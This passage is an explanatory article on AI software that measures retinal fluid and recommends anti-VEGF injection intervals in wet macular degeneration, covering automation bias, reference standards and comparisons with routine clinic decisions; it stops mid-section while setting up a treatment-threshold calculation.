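# AI Treatment Recommendations in Eye Care: When Clinicians Should Defer and When They Should Override

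## Eye treatment decisions and the AI tools that inform them

Neovascular age-related macular degeneration (nAMD), or wet AMD, is a disease of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the macula, the small central area used for reading and recognising faces, and leak fluid under and into it. Untreated, the leak can destroy central vision. The standard treatment is to inject the eye with a drug that blocks vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF), the protein that makes the vessels grow and leak. Each anti-VEGF injection suppresses the disease for some weeks, so patients need repeated injections, often for years. Hogg, Talks and colleagues (2025), in *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring*, put the usual number at four to twelve a year in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

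At each visit, someone has to decide how long the eye can safely wait for the next injection, based mainly on a scan. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now measure the fluid shown on that scan, and some products also suggest whether the eye needs treatment. A clinician usually makes the final decision. Whether the clinician should defer to the software (adopt its assessment when it differs from their own) or override it (act against its assessment) depends partly on what the software supplies, which ranges from a single number to a complete decision.

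### One visit to the clinic

One hypothetical but ordinary patient is an 81-year-old woman with nAMD in her left eye. Her treatment began with three "loading" injections four weeks apart and a fourth eight weeks later. Since then, her clinic has followed a treat-and-extend schedule, which lengthens the gap between injections while the eye is stable and shortens it when the disease returns. She now visits the clinic every ten weeks.

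The visit starts with a vision test on a standard letter chart. She scores 65 letters, down from 67 last time. A drop of two letters means little; UK and Taiwanese guidance both treat a loss of five or more as significant. She then has an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses reflected light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The clinician scrolls through the slices looking for fluid, which appears as dark spaces within the retina (intraretinal fluid) or beneath it (subretinal fluid). The clinician may also look for new bleeding or for a pigment epithelial detachment, a blister under the retina's lowest layer.

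She then has her injection whatever the scan shows, because every treat-and-extend visit includes one. The judgement of disease activity sets the date of the next injection, which for this patient will be in roughly eight, ten or twelve weeks. Under the older "as-needed" approach, as *Comparison of treatment routine using aflibercept* (a 2025 trial paper) explains, the patient attends regularly and receives an injection only if the disease is active that day.

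Specialist panels have written rules for choosing the interval between injections. *Recommendations by a UK expert panel on an aflibercept treat-and-extend pathway* (Ross, Downey and colleagues, 2020) advises shortening the interval when intraretinal fluid is present, because studies link it to worse vision. It allows an exception for fluid unchanged over three visits, since some long-standing cysts reflect permanent retinal damage that injections cannot reverse. The advice for subretinal fluid is less strict. Clinicians should shorten the interval if the fluid is new or growing, but may keep or even extend it if the fluid is stable and nothing else looks active. A later UK pathway for a stronger dose of the same drug, *Aflibercept 8 mg treat-and-extend pathway* (Gale, Awad and colleagues, 2026), permits intervals of up to 24 weeks, compared with 16 for the older dose. If disease returns,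 the patient goes back to the last interval at which the eye was stable. Bayer, which sells the drug, funded both panels.

Other experts use slightly different criteria. The Taiwanese consensus *Optimal approaches and criteria to treat-and-extend regimen implementation* lists a dry retina as its condition for extending the treatment interval, and keeps the interval unchanged if fluid is present but has not increased.

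Suppose our patient has a thin layer of subretinal fluid that was also there ten weeks ago. If it has not changed, the UK criteria let her stay at ten weeks or try twelve. If it has grown, she should come back sooner. The clinician must therefore judge whether a small, irregular pocket of fluid is larger than it was on scans taken ten weeks earlier. Clinicians find this hard, particularly in advanced disease, where *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration* notes that degenerative cysts make small amounts of fluid difficult to identify reliably. Many patients never reach a fluid-free macula, so checking only whether fluid is present is not enough to guide the decision.

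### What a wrong interval costs

Undertreatment means leaving too long between injections, so the disease reactivates before the next visit and the patient may lose vision permanently. The risk rises with the interval, and Ross and colleagues cite a study in which it reached 20.9% at 16 weeks. Overtreatment means injecting more often than the eye requires. Each extra injection means another journey and another needle in the eye for the patient, carries a small risk of serious infection, and costs the health service about £800 at the drug's list price.

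For one patient, undertreatment is plainly the worse error. For a clinic, the difference is smaller because an unnecessary appointment for one person can delay a necessary one for someone else, so a tool that classifies too many eyes as active is not automatically safe. Gale and colleagues report figures from the Royal College of Ophthalmologists in which only 21% of eyes with referral data received a first injection within the recommended two weeks of referral, and only 66% completed the loading injections on time. Hogg and colleagues quote an estimate that the yearly cost of care per patient, excluding the drug, is £845 in a service that can meet demand and £13,960 in one that cannot. The second figure comes from a scenario analysis and deserves some caution, but care clearly costs more when a service cannot meet demand.

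Trial evidence also suggests that doctors can tolerate some subretinal fluid without harming patients. In the FLUID trial, which Ross and colleagues summarise, doctors aimed to clear all subretinal fluid in one group and tolerated a layer less than 200 micrometres deep in the other. Vision after two years was comparable. Patients in the group where fluid was tolerated averaged 15.8 injections, against 17 in the other group, and 29.6% of them reached and kept a 12-week treatment interval, against 15.0%.

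### From scan to recommendation

An OCT scan of the macula is a stack of slices, and the most common machines produce between 97 and 193 in a full volume. *Artificial intelligence in assessing progression of age-related macular degeneration* reports that outlining the fluid by hand on every slice took up to 15 hours per scan. Clinicians instead judge the fluid by eye or use the average thickness of the central retina as a stand-in. *Rethinking Clinical Trials in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* explains that thickness is a poor substitute because it mainly reflects intraretinal fluid, while most of the leaked fluid lies deeper.

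AI tools automatically outline fluid and tissue layers on retinal scans, a task known as segmentation. Developers train a neural network on scans annotated by experts until it can assign each point of a new scan to a category such as intraretinal fluid, subretinal fluid or a layer of healthy tissue. The output is a coloured overlay on the original images.

The software then counts the points in each fluid category and multiplies each count by the volume that one point represents. The Vienna Fluid Monitor, described in *Artificial intelligence in the management of anti-VEGF treatment*, shows the volume of each type of fluid in nanolitres and plots it over successive visits. Subtracting the last visit's volume from today's gives the change that our patient's clinician was trying to judge by eye.

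Before a change in fluid volume can guide treatment, someone must decide how much growth counts as active disease. Hogg and colleagues, for example, tested a rule that classified an eye as active if intraretinal fluid had grown by more than 1 nanolitre or subretinal fluid by more than 2 nanolitres. Either the software or the clinician can apply such a threshold, and a final rule can be to shorten the treatment interval if the eye is active.

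These quantities are tiny. If each point in the scan represents a block of tissue 10 by 4 by 125 micrometres (round figures for illustration), one nanolitre corresponds to 200 points, while a single slice may contain a quarter of a million. A small patch of tissue mislabelled at one visit but not the other is enough to cross the threshold. The clinician can catch such an error by looking at the overlay, but not from the final number alone.

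The German product deepeye TPS outlines fluid, but a separate neural network produces its activity score, from 0 to 100, directly from the scan. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score of 50 or more becomes "inject" and a lower one "watch-and-wait". The system receives only the current scan, without earlier scans, the patient's vision or the present treatment interval, so it cannot tell stable fluid from growing fluid. Its two answers also fit the as-needed approach better than treat-and-extend, where the patient will have her injection today regardless and the clinician must decide whether she should return in, for example, eight weeks or twelve. Rothaus and colleagues describe the score as a signal of activity, not a full treat-and-extend planning tool.

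### Four kinds of output, and which products supply them

| Output | What the clinic receives | Example | What the clinician still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Subretinal fluid 3 nl, previously 1 nl" | Vienna Fluid Monitor | Whether the change matters, and what to do |
| Diagnosis or activity label | "Active", or a score of 62 out of 100 | deepeye TPS score | Whether and when to treat |
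| Treatment recommendation | "Inject" | deepeye TPS with its threshold of 50 | Whether to follow it |
| Autonomous decision | "Negative; rescreen in 12 months" | IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease | Nothing before the result takes effect |

The boundaries matter because each step down the table moves a judgement from the clinician to the software. A clinician who disagrees with a measurement can look at the overlay and see where the disagreement lies. If the software outputs only "inject", there may be nothing to inspect, and the recommendation may rest on wrong assumptions about the patient even when its facts about the scan are right.

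Most approved products for nAMD are in the first row. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) searched for every AI product approved in Europe, Australia or the United States for analysing eye images. They found 36, from 28 manufacturers. Regulators had approved 35 in the European Union, eight in Australia and three in the United States. Most analysed retinal photographs, and the most common task was finding diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to retinal blood vessels. Only seven analysed OCT scans. All seven were segmentation tools, and not all were for nAMD.

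When the reviewers searched the literature in July 2024, they found little evidence for these seven products. Five had only retrospective studies, in which researchers ran the software on stored scans, and the reviewers found no peer-reviewed evidence for the other two. The AI's output affected patient care in only 11 of the 131 studies across all 36 products, and all 11 were about screening for diabetic retinopathy.

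Since then, the deepeye system received its CE mark, the sign of European approval, in May 2025. It is the clearest case of an approved product that goes beyond measurement and makes a recommendation about nAMD treatment. Its makers intend the report to support clinicians, not replace them. American approvals have been narrower. All three US products in the review detect diabetic retinopathy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also authorised Scanly, an OCT machine that nAMD patients use at home. Its software estimates the volume of the dark spaces that usually correspond to fluid. The intended-use statement in Notal Vision's *Trade Journals & Press* excludes using the device to make treatment decisions. For the last row of the table, Hogg and colleagues found that none of the OCT products that could monitor nAMD was approved for autonomous use, so a qualified professional must still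 make the decisions.

Autonomous AI can screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images first. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first autonomous AI medical device with FDA approval in 2018, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*. A clinic uploads photographs of the patient's retinas, and if the quality is good enough, the software returns one of two results. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* lists these as a referral to an eye professional or a repeat screen in 12 months.

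The task suits this approach better than nAMD monitoring does. It involves answering one question from one set of photographs. A positive result leads to a human examination, so a false positive is checked before anyone treats the patient, but a false negative goes unchecked for a year. In nAMD, the answer depends on the previous scan and the treatment history, and a wrong answer changes when the patient receives a drug that the eye already relies on.

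### How advice can mislead its user

When a clinician makes the decision, an AI tool's effect depends on how the clinician uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes it as common in medical decision-making and says that it can be reduced but not reliably eliminated. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make it more likely, and a busy injection clinic has most of these.

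The bias produces two sorts of mistake. A commission error is a mistake that someone makes by following wrong advice. Rothaus and colleagues show a scan on which deepeye mistook a partial-thickness hole in the macula for intraretinal fluid and gave a score of 62, above the threshold for injection. A clinician who shortened the interval on the strength of that score would commit such an error. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the system gave no prompt. Another of their scans contained subretinal hyperreflective material, a bright deposit that can signal active disease. The report did not feature it and the score was 18. A clinician who glanced at the report and did not scroll through the slices could miss it. (These are errors by the software. The doctors in the study never saw its output, so nobody was misled.)

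The two can be hard to separate in practice. A green "stable" label on an eye with active disease is wrong advice, but it leads the clinician to stop looking, much as the absence of an alert does. This may be the most worrying case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal, and that people are least likely to catch mistakes by a system that has usually been right.

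Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. It can affect even someone who rejects the advice. For example, a clinician who would have chosen eight weeks unaided might see the software suggest fourteen, think that far too long, and settle on eleven.

The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a clinician rejects correct advice that would have improved the decision. If the software correctly reports that intraretinal fluid has doubled on slices near the edge of the scan, and the clinician attributes this to a poor image and extends the interval, the patient loses the benefit of the correct finding. Remedies for automation bias can make under-reliance worse, because a clinician who has learned to distrust the software will also distrust it when it is right.

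### Why agreement is not evidence of bias

How often clinicians follow the AI is, by itself, a nearly useless measure of over-reliance. A good clinician and a good tool will agree on most eyes because both are usually right.

A made-up example shows what has to be measured instead. Clinicians judge 100 scans as active or stable, first alone and then, after a gap, again with AI advice. The AI is right on 90 scans and wrong on 10.

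| | Clinicians right, alone | Clinicians right, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 scans where the AI is right | 78 | 88 |
| 10 scans where the AI is wrong | 7 | 3 |
| All 100 scans | 85 | 91 |

Agreement with the AI rises from 81 scans to 95. Ten of the 14 extra agreements are corrections, and four are new mistakes. Those four are the commission errors, and they appear only in the row where the AI is wrong. In the row above, clinicians still rejected correct advice on two scans. Overall accuracy improved by six points, so a study that reported only the bottom row would have found a real benefit but missed the bias, which is also real.

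An experiment on how wrong advice affects clinicians needs enough cases where the advice is wrong. Researchers usually have to plant these cases, because a good tool makes few errors. The experiment also needs a comparison without advice, since clinicians would have got some of the hard cases wrong anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a drug-prescribing experiment that had both. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no system.

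### Who decides what was right

All of this depends on knowing which eyes truly had active disease. Studies establish this with a reference standard, against which they judge both clinicians and AI. In nAMD research, this standard is often the assessment of a reading centre, where trained graders examine scans without knowing what the clinic decided.

Two measures show how far to trust a tool's results. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of eyes the tool labels active that are active by the reference standard. A low PPV means overtreatment. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of eyes the tool labels stable that are stable by the same standard, and a low NPV means undertreatment.

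In the study by Rothaus and colleagues, the software assessed 429 examinations and recommended "inject" for 148 and "watch-and-wait" for 281. The treating doctors had made the same decision in 115 of the 148 "inject" cases, a positive predictive value of 77.7%, and in 242 of the 281 "watch-and-wait" cases, a negative predictive value of 86.1%. Senior specialists then reviewed the disputed cases with full clinical information. Measured against that review, the same software recommendations were correct in 122 of 148 cases (82.4%) and 245 of 281 (87.2%). Even by this standard, about one in eight "watch-and-wait" recommendations was for an eye that the senior specialists would have injected.

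Predictive values also depend on how many patients need treatment. In this sample, 37% of examinations warranted an injection by the senior standard. In a clinic where only 10% did, the same software would have a PPV of about 47%, which is lower than in this sample, and a higher NPV of about 97%, even if it distinguished active eyes from stable ones equally well. A manufacturer's predictive values from one hospital therefore do not transfer directly to another.

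Reference standards also have weaknesses. The senior specialists re-graded every case in which doctor and software had disagreed, but only 25 of the 357 in which they had agreed, so most mistakes that both made would have counted as correct. Ong and colleagues reviewed 167 datasets that researchers had used to test the accuracy of approved eye products. They found that 29 relied on a single grader, and they could not establish the number of graders for about a third. A panel that labels a scan "active" is also giving an expert opinion about the need for treatment, without knowing whether the patient would have lost any sight by waiting another two weeks.

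## AI assessments compared with routine treatment decisions

Researchers can test whether an AI's advice is worth following by running the software on scans that clinics have already used to make decisions, then comparing how often the software and the clinics agree with an independent expert. Hogg and colleagues did this in 2025 for nAMD care at two English hospitals, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the Newcastle Eye Centre. By their reference standard, the software missed far less active disease than the clinics had. This is a serious argument for deferring to the software, although no clinician in the study saw its output.

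### Design of the English study

The researchers assembled 521 pairs of scans from 468 patients, with each pair taken at two consecutive visits during treatment. The question was whether the disease had worsened between visits ("active") or was stable or improving ("stable").

The researchers had to infer each of the clinics' answers from the change in the planned treatment interval and, at Newcastle only, from free-text notes as well. These decisions came from whole services, not just senior retina specialists. The study's protocol, *Safety and efficacy of an artificial intelligence-enabled decision tool for treatment decisions* (Hogg, Brittain and colleagues, 2023), lists nurses, optometrists and trainees among the people who ran consultations at Newcastle.

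The reference standard came from the Moorfields Ophthalmic Reading Centre, whose graders did not know the clinic's decisions. Under the protocol, they received both scans, the patient's vision at both visits and a short treatment history, including the number of injections so far and the interval at which the disease had last been active. The software, a segmentation tool that Moorfields had developed with an industry partner, received only the two scans. A simple rule then classified the disease as "active" or "stable" based on the change in fluid volume.

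Patients and carers who advised on the protocol worried most about losing sight through undertreatment, so the researchers made negative predictive value (NPV) their main measure. They divided the AI's NPV by that of routine care. The AI would count as no worse than routine care if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was above 0.90, and as better than routine care if it was above 1.11.

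### Fewer misses, but about as many false alarms

The reading centre judged the disease active at 130 of the 521 visits. The table compares both kinds of assessment with the reading centre's judgements. Hogg and colleagues report the AI's errors as counts, and the counts for routine care are calculated from their percentages.

| | Routine care | AI with fluid thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Active, called active | 61 | 115 |
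| Active, called stable (missed) | 69 | 15 |
| Stable, called active (false alarm) | 86 | 84 |
| Stable, called stable | 305 | 307 |
| PPV (95% interval) | 41.5% (17.8–62.3%) | 57.8% (29.4–76.0%) |
| NPV (95% interval) | 81.6% (57.3–81.6%) | 95.3% (85.5–97.9%) |

The intervals for the two NPVs are wide, and the one for routine care ends at the estimate itself, which is probably a misprint. The ratio of the two NPVs is more precise, at 1.17 with an interval of 1.11 to 1.23. This clearly shows that the AI was no worse than routine care. The evidence that it was better is less clear, because the lower limit, as rounded, equals the 1.11 margin for superiority.

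About 18 of every 100 eyes that the clinics treated as stable were active by the reading centre's standard, compared with about five of every 100 that the AI classified as stable. The difference was similar at both hospitals.

The AI raised almost as many false alarms as the clinics did (84 against 86), so Hogg and colleagues' conclusion that such a tool could reduce unnecessary treatment and ease demand on clinics needs qualification. They report that the AI's positive predictive value (PPV) was 1.39 times that of routine care (interval 1.10 to 1.76). Its PPV was higher because it correctly identified 54 more active eyes, which made false alarms a smaller share of the eyes it called active. It called 199 eyes active, while the clinics called 147. A service that shortened the interval for every eye the AI called active would therefore have booked more early appointments than these clinics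 did, most of them justified. It might still save appointments by extending the interval for every eye the AI called stable, where a cautious clinician often keeps it unchanged, but the study did not measure this.

### Choosing how much fluid counts

The protocol initially used a different rule, under which an eye counted as active if the volume of intraretinal fluid, subretinal fluid or the retina itself had grown by more than 5%. The protocol allowed the team to adjust this rule based on early data, because nobody knew how measured volumes correspond to what clinicians mean by "more fluid".

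The team explored candidate rules on the Newcastle scans. Rules based on the two types of fluid did better when they left out subretinal hyperreflective material, the bright deposit that can also signal activity. Fixed volumes then worked better than percentages, probably because a percentage rule is far too sensitive when there is little fluid at the start. For example, 5% of a 2-nanolitre pocket is a tenth of a nanolitre. Finally, the team raised the fixed thresholds one nanolitre at a time until NPV began to fall. This produced the rule mentioned earlier, with thresholds of 1 nanolitre for intraretinal fluid and 2 for subretinal fluid. The researchers wanted thresholds that a clinician could remember, and this simplicity does not seem to have made the rule perform worse. They also trained two statistical models on the same measurements, and neither beat the rule on both PPV and NPV.

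The simplest candidate rule classified any measured increase as active disease. It detected active eyes about as well as the final rule, with the same NPV ratio of 1.17, but its PPV works out at about 39%, slightly lower than that of routine care (ratio 0.94, interval 0.75 to 1.19).

The reason is measurement noise. Two scans of an unchanged eye never give exactly the same volume, because the image quality differs a little and the software draws the edge of a fluid pocket slightly differently. By chance alone, the second measurement will often be the higher one. The any-increase rule also gave each eye three chances to trigger it, since it counted intraretinal fluid, subretinal fluid and hyperreflective material. If each of these were as likely to drift up as down, independently of the others, at least one would rise in seven out of eight stable eyes. The true figure must be much lower, as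 many eyes have no measurable fluid at all, but the direction is clear. A threshold of a nanolitre or two ignores most of this drift. (Dropping the hyperreflective material may account for part of the improvement, because the two rules differ in that respect too.)

With a rise in subretinal fluid from 1 to 3 nanolitres, the 81-year-old patient described earlier would count as active under the any-increase rule but stable under the final rule, which requires a rise of more than 2 nanolitres.

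Clinicians seem to apply their own threshold for fluid change without giving it a number. In *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*, the software measured a median change of under 1 nanolitre when most members of a professional group called the fluid unchanged. Retina specialists who had to choose a threshold for home-scanner alerts set it higher, at medians of 5 nanolitres for intraretinal fluid and 5.5 for subretinal fluid, with a wide spread between cases (Heier, 2024, *Clinical Use of Home OCT Data to Manage Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*). A single threshold may not suit every eye. Ophthalmology Times' *Study finds value in home OCT monitoring* reports that, in a study of 180 patients with home scanners, tailoring thresholds to the patient raised the software's sensitivity from 90% to 99.1% without adding false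 positives.

Thresholds tend to look good on the scans used to tune them, and half of the pooled figures in the table come from the Newcastle scans used for tuning. Moorfields is a fairer test because the team applied the finished rule there to new patients and a different make of scanner. The error counts there imply a PPV of 61% and an NPV of 94% for the AI, against 40% and 82% for the clinic, so the AI's advantage held on data not used to choose the rule. However, Moorfields supplied the software, the reading centre and one of the two clinics. The researchers kept the software's training images out of the test, but a test at a third hospital with a different reading centre would be more convincing.

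### Where the AI went wrong

In 57 cases, the AI made an error that routine care had avoided. It raised a false alarm in 53 of them and missed disease in the other four. If clinicians had followed the AI in all 57, the harm would have been mostly unnecessary early injections.

An ophthalmologist reviewed the images for each of these cases. In 18 of the 37 at Newcastle, the reviewer could see immediately that the software had marked fluid in places or shapes that made no anatomical sense. In one, the retina lay at a slant and part of the image had folded back on itself like a reflection, and the software labelled some of this artefact as intraretinal fluid. All 18 cases had at least one slice that was cropped, dim or grainy. Duplicated slices may also have magnified the software's mistakes at Newcastle. The scans there contained 25 slices but the software required 49, so the researchers duplicated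 24 of them, and fluid wrongly marked on a duplicated slice would have counted twice.

The 20 errors at Moorfields were subtler. Most arose where the retina was thickened and spongy and the slice was of poor quality. The software counted some of that tissue as intraretinal fluid at one visit but not the other, so it measured a change in volume when the eye had not changed. A clinician would find this much harder to spot, because the coloured overlay looks plausible on each scan on its own.

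Among the Newcastle errors, nine involved eyes with a large pigment epithelial detachment, and three involved eyes with the thin retina typical of severe short sight. These numbers are too small to give error rates, and the records did not label short sight, so it is unknown how often the software handled such eyes correctly. Accuracy did not differ significantly by age, sex, ethnicity or diabetes, but some of the groups were very small (31 visits by Asian patients, for example). The link between errors and poor images fits the wider literature. In the systematic review *Integrating Human Expertise With Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models for Optical Coherence Tomography*, Awan, Elsaigh and colleagues (2025) also identify low-quality scans and atypical cases as those where fluid segmentation remains difficult.

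This is probably the most useful part of the study for clinicians. About half of the Newcastle errors were the kind a person can catch by opening the overlay, and a poor scan is a warning they can see before looking at the result.

### Earlier comparisons

Older studies used software that has since been updated or replaced, so their exact figures are mostly out of date. They are now mainly useful for checking whether clinicians outside England also miss disease that software finds.

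*Retinal Specialist versus Artificial Intelligence Detection of Retinal Fluid from OCT* (Keenan, Clemons and colleagues, 2021) compared retina specialists with the Notal OCT Analyzer, an automated fluid detector. The specialists worked on the ten-year follow-on to the Age-Related Eye Disease Study 2 (AREDS2), a large American study of AMD. They and the software graded scans of 1,127 eyes from 651 participants, and both were checked against graders at a reading centre, whose readings served as the reference standard. About a third of the eyes had fluid.

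| | Specialists | Fluid detector |
|---|---|---|
| Any fluid: accuracy | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Any fluid: sensitivity (share of eyes with fluid that were identified) | 46.8% | 82.2% |
| Any fluid: specificity (share of eyes without fluid that were cleared) | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Intraretinal fluid: accuracy | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Intraretinal fluid: sensitivity | 40.3% | 76.3% |
| Subretinal fluid: accuracy | 94.6% | 86.3% |
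| Subretinal fluid: sensitivity | 58.3% | 94.0% |

The specialists missed more than half of the eyes with fluid, especially when there was little of it and it appeared on few scan slices. They rarely reported fluid that was not there. The detector found most of what they missed but raised more than four times as many false alarms (roughly 102 against 23). For subretinal fluid, the specialists were more accurate overall because only about 7% of eyes had any and the detector's false alarms outnumbered the additional cases it found. Keenan and colleagues included an employee of Notal Vision, which makes the detector.

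When these specialists reported fluid, they were right about 88% of the time, whereas the English clinics' "active" decisions were right only 41.5% of the time. The tasks differ, since the specialists reported whether fluid was present and the clinics decided when a patient should return. Still, the gap suggests that many of the English "false alarms" had causes other than misread scans. A clinician may shorten an interval out of caution or because vision has dropped.

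Time may also explain some of the missed fluid. In *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*, 17 eye professionals studied pairs of scans side by side with no time limit. Every group, including orthoptists who do not normally interpret scans, detected intraretinal fluid with a sensitivity of at least 81%, about twice the figure for the AREDS2 specialists. The test was easier, though, because the researchers had excluded pairs with very little fluid. They also used the AI's measurements as the reference standard, so the paper's conclusion that people "did not reach the high level" of the software is circular. In one pair, the software measured an increase of about 100 nanolitres in subretinal fluid, while most graders saw a decrease. The researchers suggest that the graders noticed one large pocket shrinking and overlooked several thin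 new ones. That is plausible, but with the AI as the reference standard, the graders' answer counted as wrong even if it was correct.

In *Automated artificial intelligence-based system for clinical follow-up of patients*, a Danish group (Potapenko, Thiesson and colleagues, 2022) had software propose the treatment itself. The system combined written rules for the next injection or check-up with a neural network that compared the current scan with the previous one. It referred the case to an ophthalmologist instead of making a recommendation if, for instance, the network's confidence was low, or vision had fallen with no visible disease activity to explain it.

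The test covered 200 follow-up visits in Copenhagen, half of them for eyes under active treatment. The system made its own decision in 146 cases (73%). In those cases, it matched the consensus of three experts 91.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the clinic's original decisions. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33), but the sample is also too small to establish that the two are equally good. Of the system's 12 decisions that differed from the consensus, eight were false alarms and only one was missed disease. Its handling of hard cases is more notable. In 23 visits, the three experts all disagreed at first and had to meet to reach a decision. The system referred 21 of these to a human, which suggests that its uncertainty reflected real difficulty.

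*Artificial Intelligence-Based Disease Activity Monitoring to Personalized Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration Treatment* (Mulyukov, Keane and colleagues, 2024) is a feasibility study funded by Novartis. The researchers built a model from 4,472 assessments that doctors had made during two drug trials. The model used fluid volumes, retinal thickness, vision and the time since the last injection. Ten retina specialists then reviewed 425 of the assessments, and their majority vote became the reference standard.

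| Type of case | Number reviewed | Model correct | Trial doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" (model and doctor agreed) | 73 | 96% | 96% |
| "Noisy" (model and doctor disagreed) | 87 | 84% | 16% |
| "Difficult" (model's score was unstable) | 265 | 74% | 53% |

The 16% figure describes only cases picked because the model contradicted the doctor, which made up 3.2% of all assessments. When the two clearly disagreed, the panel usually sided with the model. This is relevant to whether clinicians should defer, but the reviewed cases had also helped to train the final model. In the difficult group, the model did worse than the individual panel members, who averaged 86%, because it called too many stable eyes active. The trial doctors tended to make the opposite error. The panel changed 103 of their difficult decisions from inactive to active, and only 22 from active to inactive.

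In AREDS2 and the difficult cases from the drug trials, as in the English data, the software outperformed clinicians mainly by finding active disease they had missed, and its errors were typically false alarms. The "noisy" cases fit this pattern less well, because the panel changed 51 of the doctors' decisions from active to inactive and only 22 from inactive to active. The Danish study cannot show whether the pattern holds there, because Potapenko and colleagues report how often the clinic departed from the consensus but not how much active disease it missed.

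### From accuracy to patient care

Every one of these studies compared a clinician working alone with software working alone. In a clinic that buys a decision-support tool, clinicians decide after seeing the software's output. They could be more accurate than either alone, since in the English study the AI and the clinics often erred on different cases. They could also be no more accurate than before, if they dismiss the extra warnings as oversensitive. Hogg and colleagues think such a tool is unlikely to save much time on each patient, because clinicians spend so little time on a scan once it is on the screen.

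Some of the 69 apparent misses in routine care may have been reasoned choices. A clinician who sees slightly more fluid might still leave the interval at ten weeks because the patient is caring for a sick husband and cannot come sooner, and the study would count that as undertreatment. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the AI did well under every sensible rule they tried, so it was not simply fitted to the reading centre's habits. That answers only part of the objection, because the AI and the reading centre both relied mainly on scans and would therefore tend to agree, while the clinician had met the patient. Still, routine care's NPV would match the AI's 95.3% only if about three-quarters of the 69 misses were reasonable choices. That many seems unlikely, though nobody has checked.

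The studies also left out cases that a real clinic has to treat. The protocol required usable scans from both visits and a stated plan for the next injection, and it excluded patients on as-needed treatment. The Danish study excluded eyes whose treatment had deviated from the department's schedule, which made up 18.4% of follow-ups there. The software in the English study was not one of the three products then registered in Britain for analysing OCT scans. Another product may measure the same fluid differently, so clinicians should not apply the 1- and 2-nanolitre thresholds to it without new testing. Clinicians who do so on their own initiative may also take on more of the liability for mistakes.

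The experts behind these reference standards also vary in their judgments. The three Danish experts, who had full histories, were unanimous on treatment in only 46% of cases. The ten specialists who reviewed the drug-trial assessments were unanimous in 67%, on the simpler question of whether the disease was active. When experts disagree this often, a difference of a few percentage points in agreement with one panel or reading centre means little, but the gap in missed disease in the English study is too large to dismiss for that reason.

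These studies measured agreement with a reading centre and none followed patients' vision, so the effect of 54 fewer missed reactivations on visual acuity is still unknown. According to the protocol, a missed reactivation usually delays the next injection by two or four weeks, and about 22% of patients already wait more than four weeks too long at some point in a year. Given the FLUID trial's results on subretinal fluid, one such delay may do no lasting damage in many eyes, but the risk is greater with repeated delays in an eye with growing intraretinal fluid.

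## A decision rule for disagreements between clinician and AI

The software's rule classifies the 81-year-old patient's eye as stable despite the small rise in her subretinal fluid. Her clinician thinks the disease is coming back and wants to see her in eight weeks instead of ten.

In the English study, the AI agreed with the reading centre at 81% of visits and the clinics at 70%, but these percentages don't show whom to follow when the AI and the clinician disagree. They include the two-thirds of visits at which the AI and the clinic gave the same answer, and they treat an unnecessary early injection and a missed reactivation as equally serious errors. When the clinician judges an eye active and the AI classifies it as stable, the clinician needs to know how often such eyes are active, and how high that figure must be to justify shortening the interval between injections.

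### Counting the four combinations

Hogg and colleagues do not report how many eyes were active under each combination of opinions, so the breakdown in this section comes from arithmetic on their published figures.

The clinics' totals, given earlier, follow from their PPV of 41.5% and NPV of 81.6%. If the clinics called n eyes active, 0.415n of these were active, and so were 18.4% of the rest. Together these must make the 130 active eyes that the reading centre found among the 521:

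0.415n + 0.184 × (521 − n) = 130

This gives an n of about 148. The whole numbers that match both percentages are 61 active eyes among the 147 the clinics called active, and 69 among the 374 they called stable. Calculating each hospital separately gives the same totals.

The overlap follows from the error counts. The AI missed 15 active eyes and the clinics caught four of them, so both missed 11. The clinics caught 61 active eyes, so the AI also caught 57 of those, and it caught another 58 that the clinics missed. Among the stable eyes, the AI raised 84 false alarms and the clinics avoided 53 of them, so both raised 31. The clinics raised 86 false alarms, so 55 were theirs alone.

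| Clinic's opinion | AI's opinion | Visits | Active by the reading centre | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 88 | 57 | 64.8% |
| Stable | Active | 111 | 58 | 52.3% |
| Active | Stable | 59 | 4 | 6.8% |
| Stable | Stable | 263 | 11 | 4.2% |

The AI was right in 113 of the 170 disagreements, but its accuracy depended on which reading was "active". It was right in 55 of 59 cases when only the clinic's reading was "active", and in about half of cases when only its own was.

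In the table, an "active" rating from the AI, compared with "stable", was associated with about 25 times higher odds of active disease for a given clinic rating, while an "active" rating from the clinic raised the odds only about 1.7 times for a given AI rating. The AI and the reading centre both rely on scans, which probably explains part of this difference.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the eye is active, given both opinions. Let C_over be the harm from overtreating a stable eye, and C_under the harm from undertreating an active one, counting every kind of harm described earlier.

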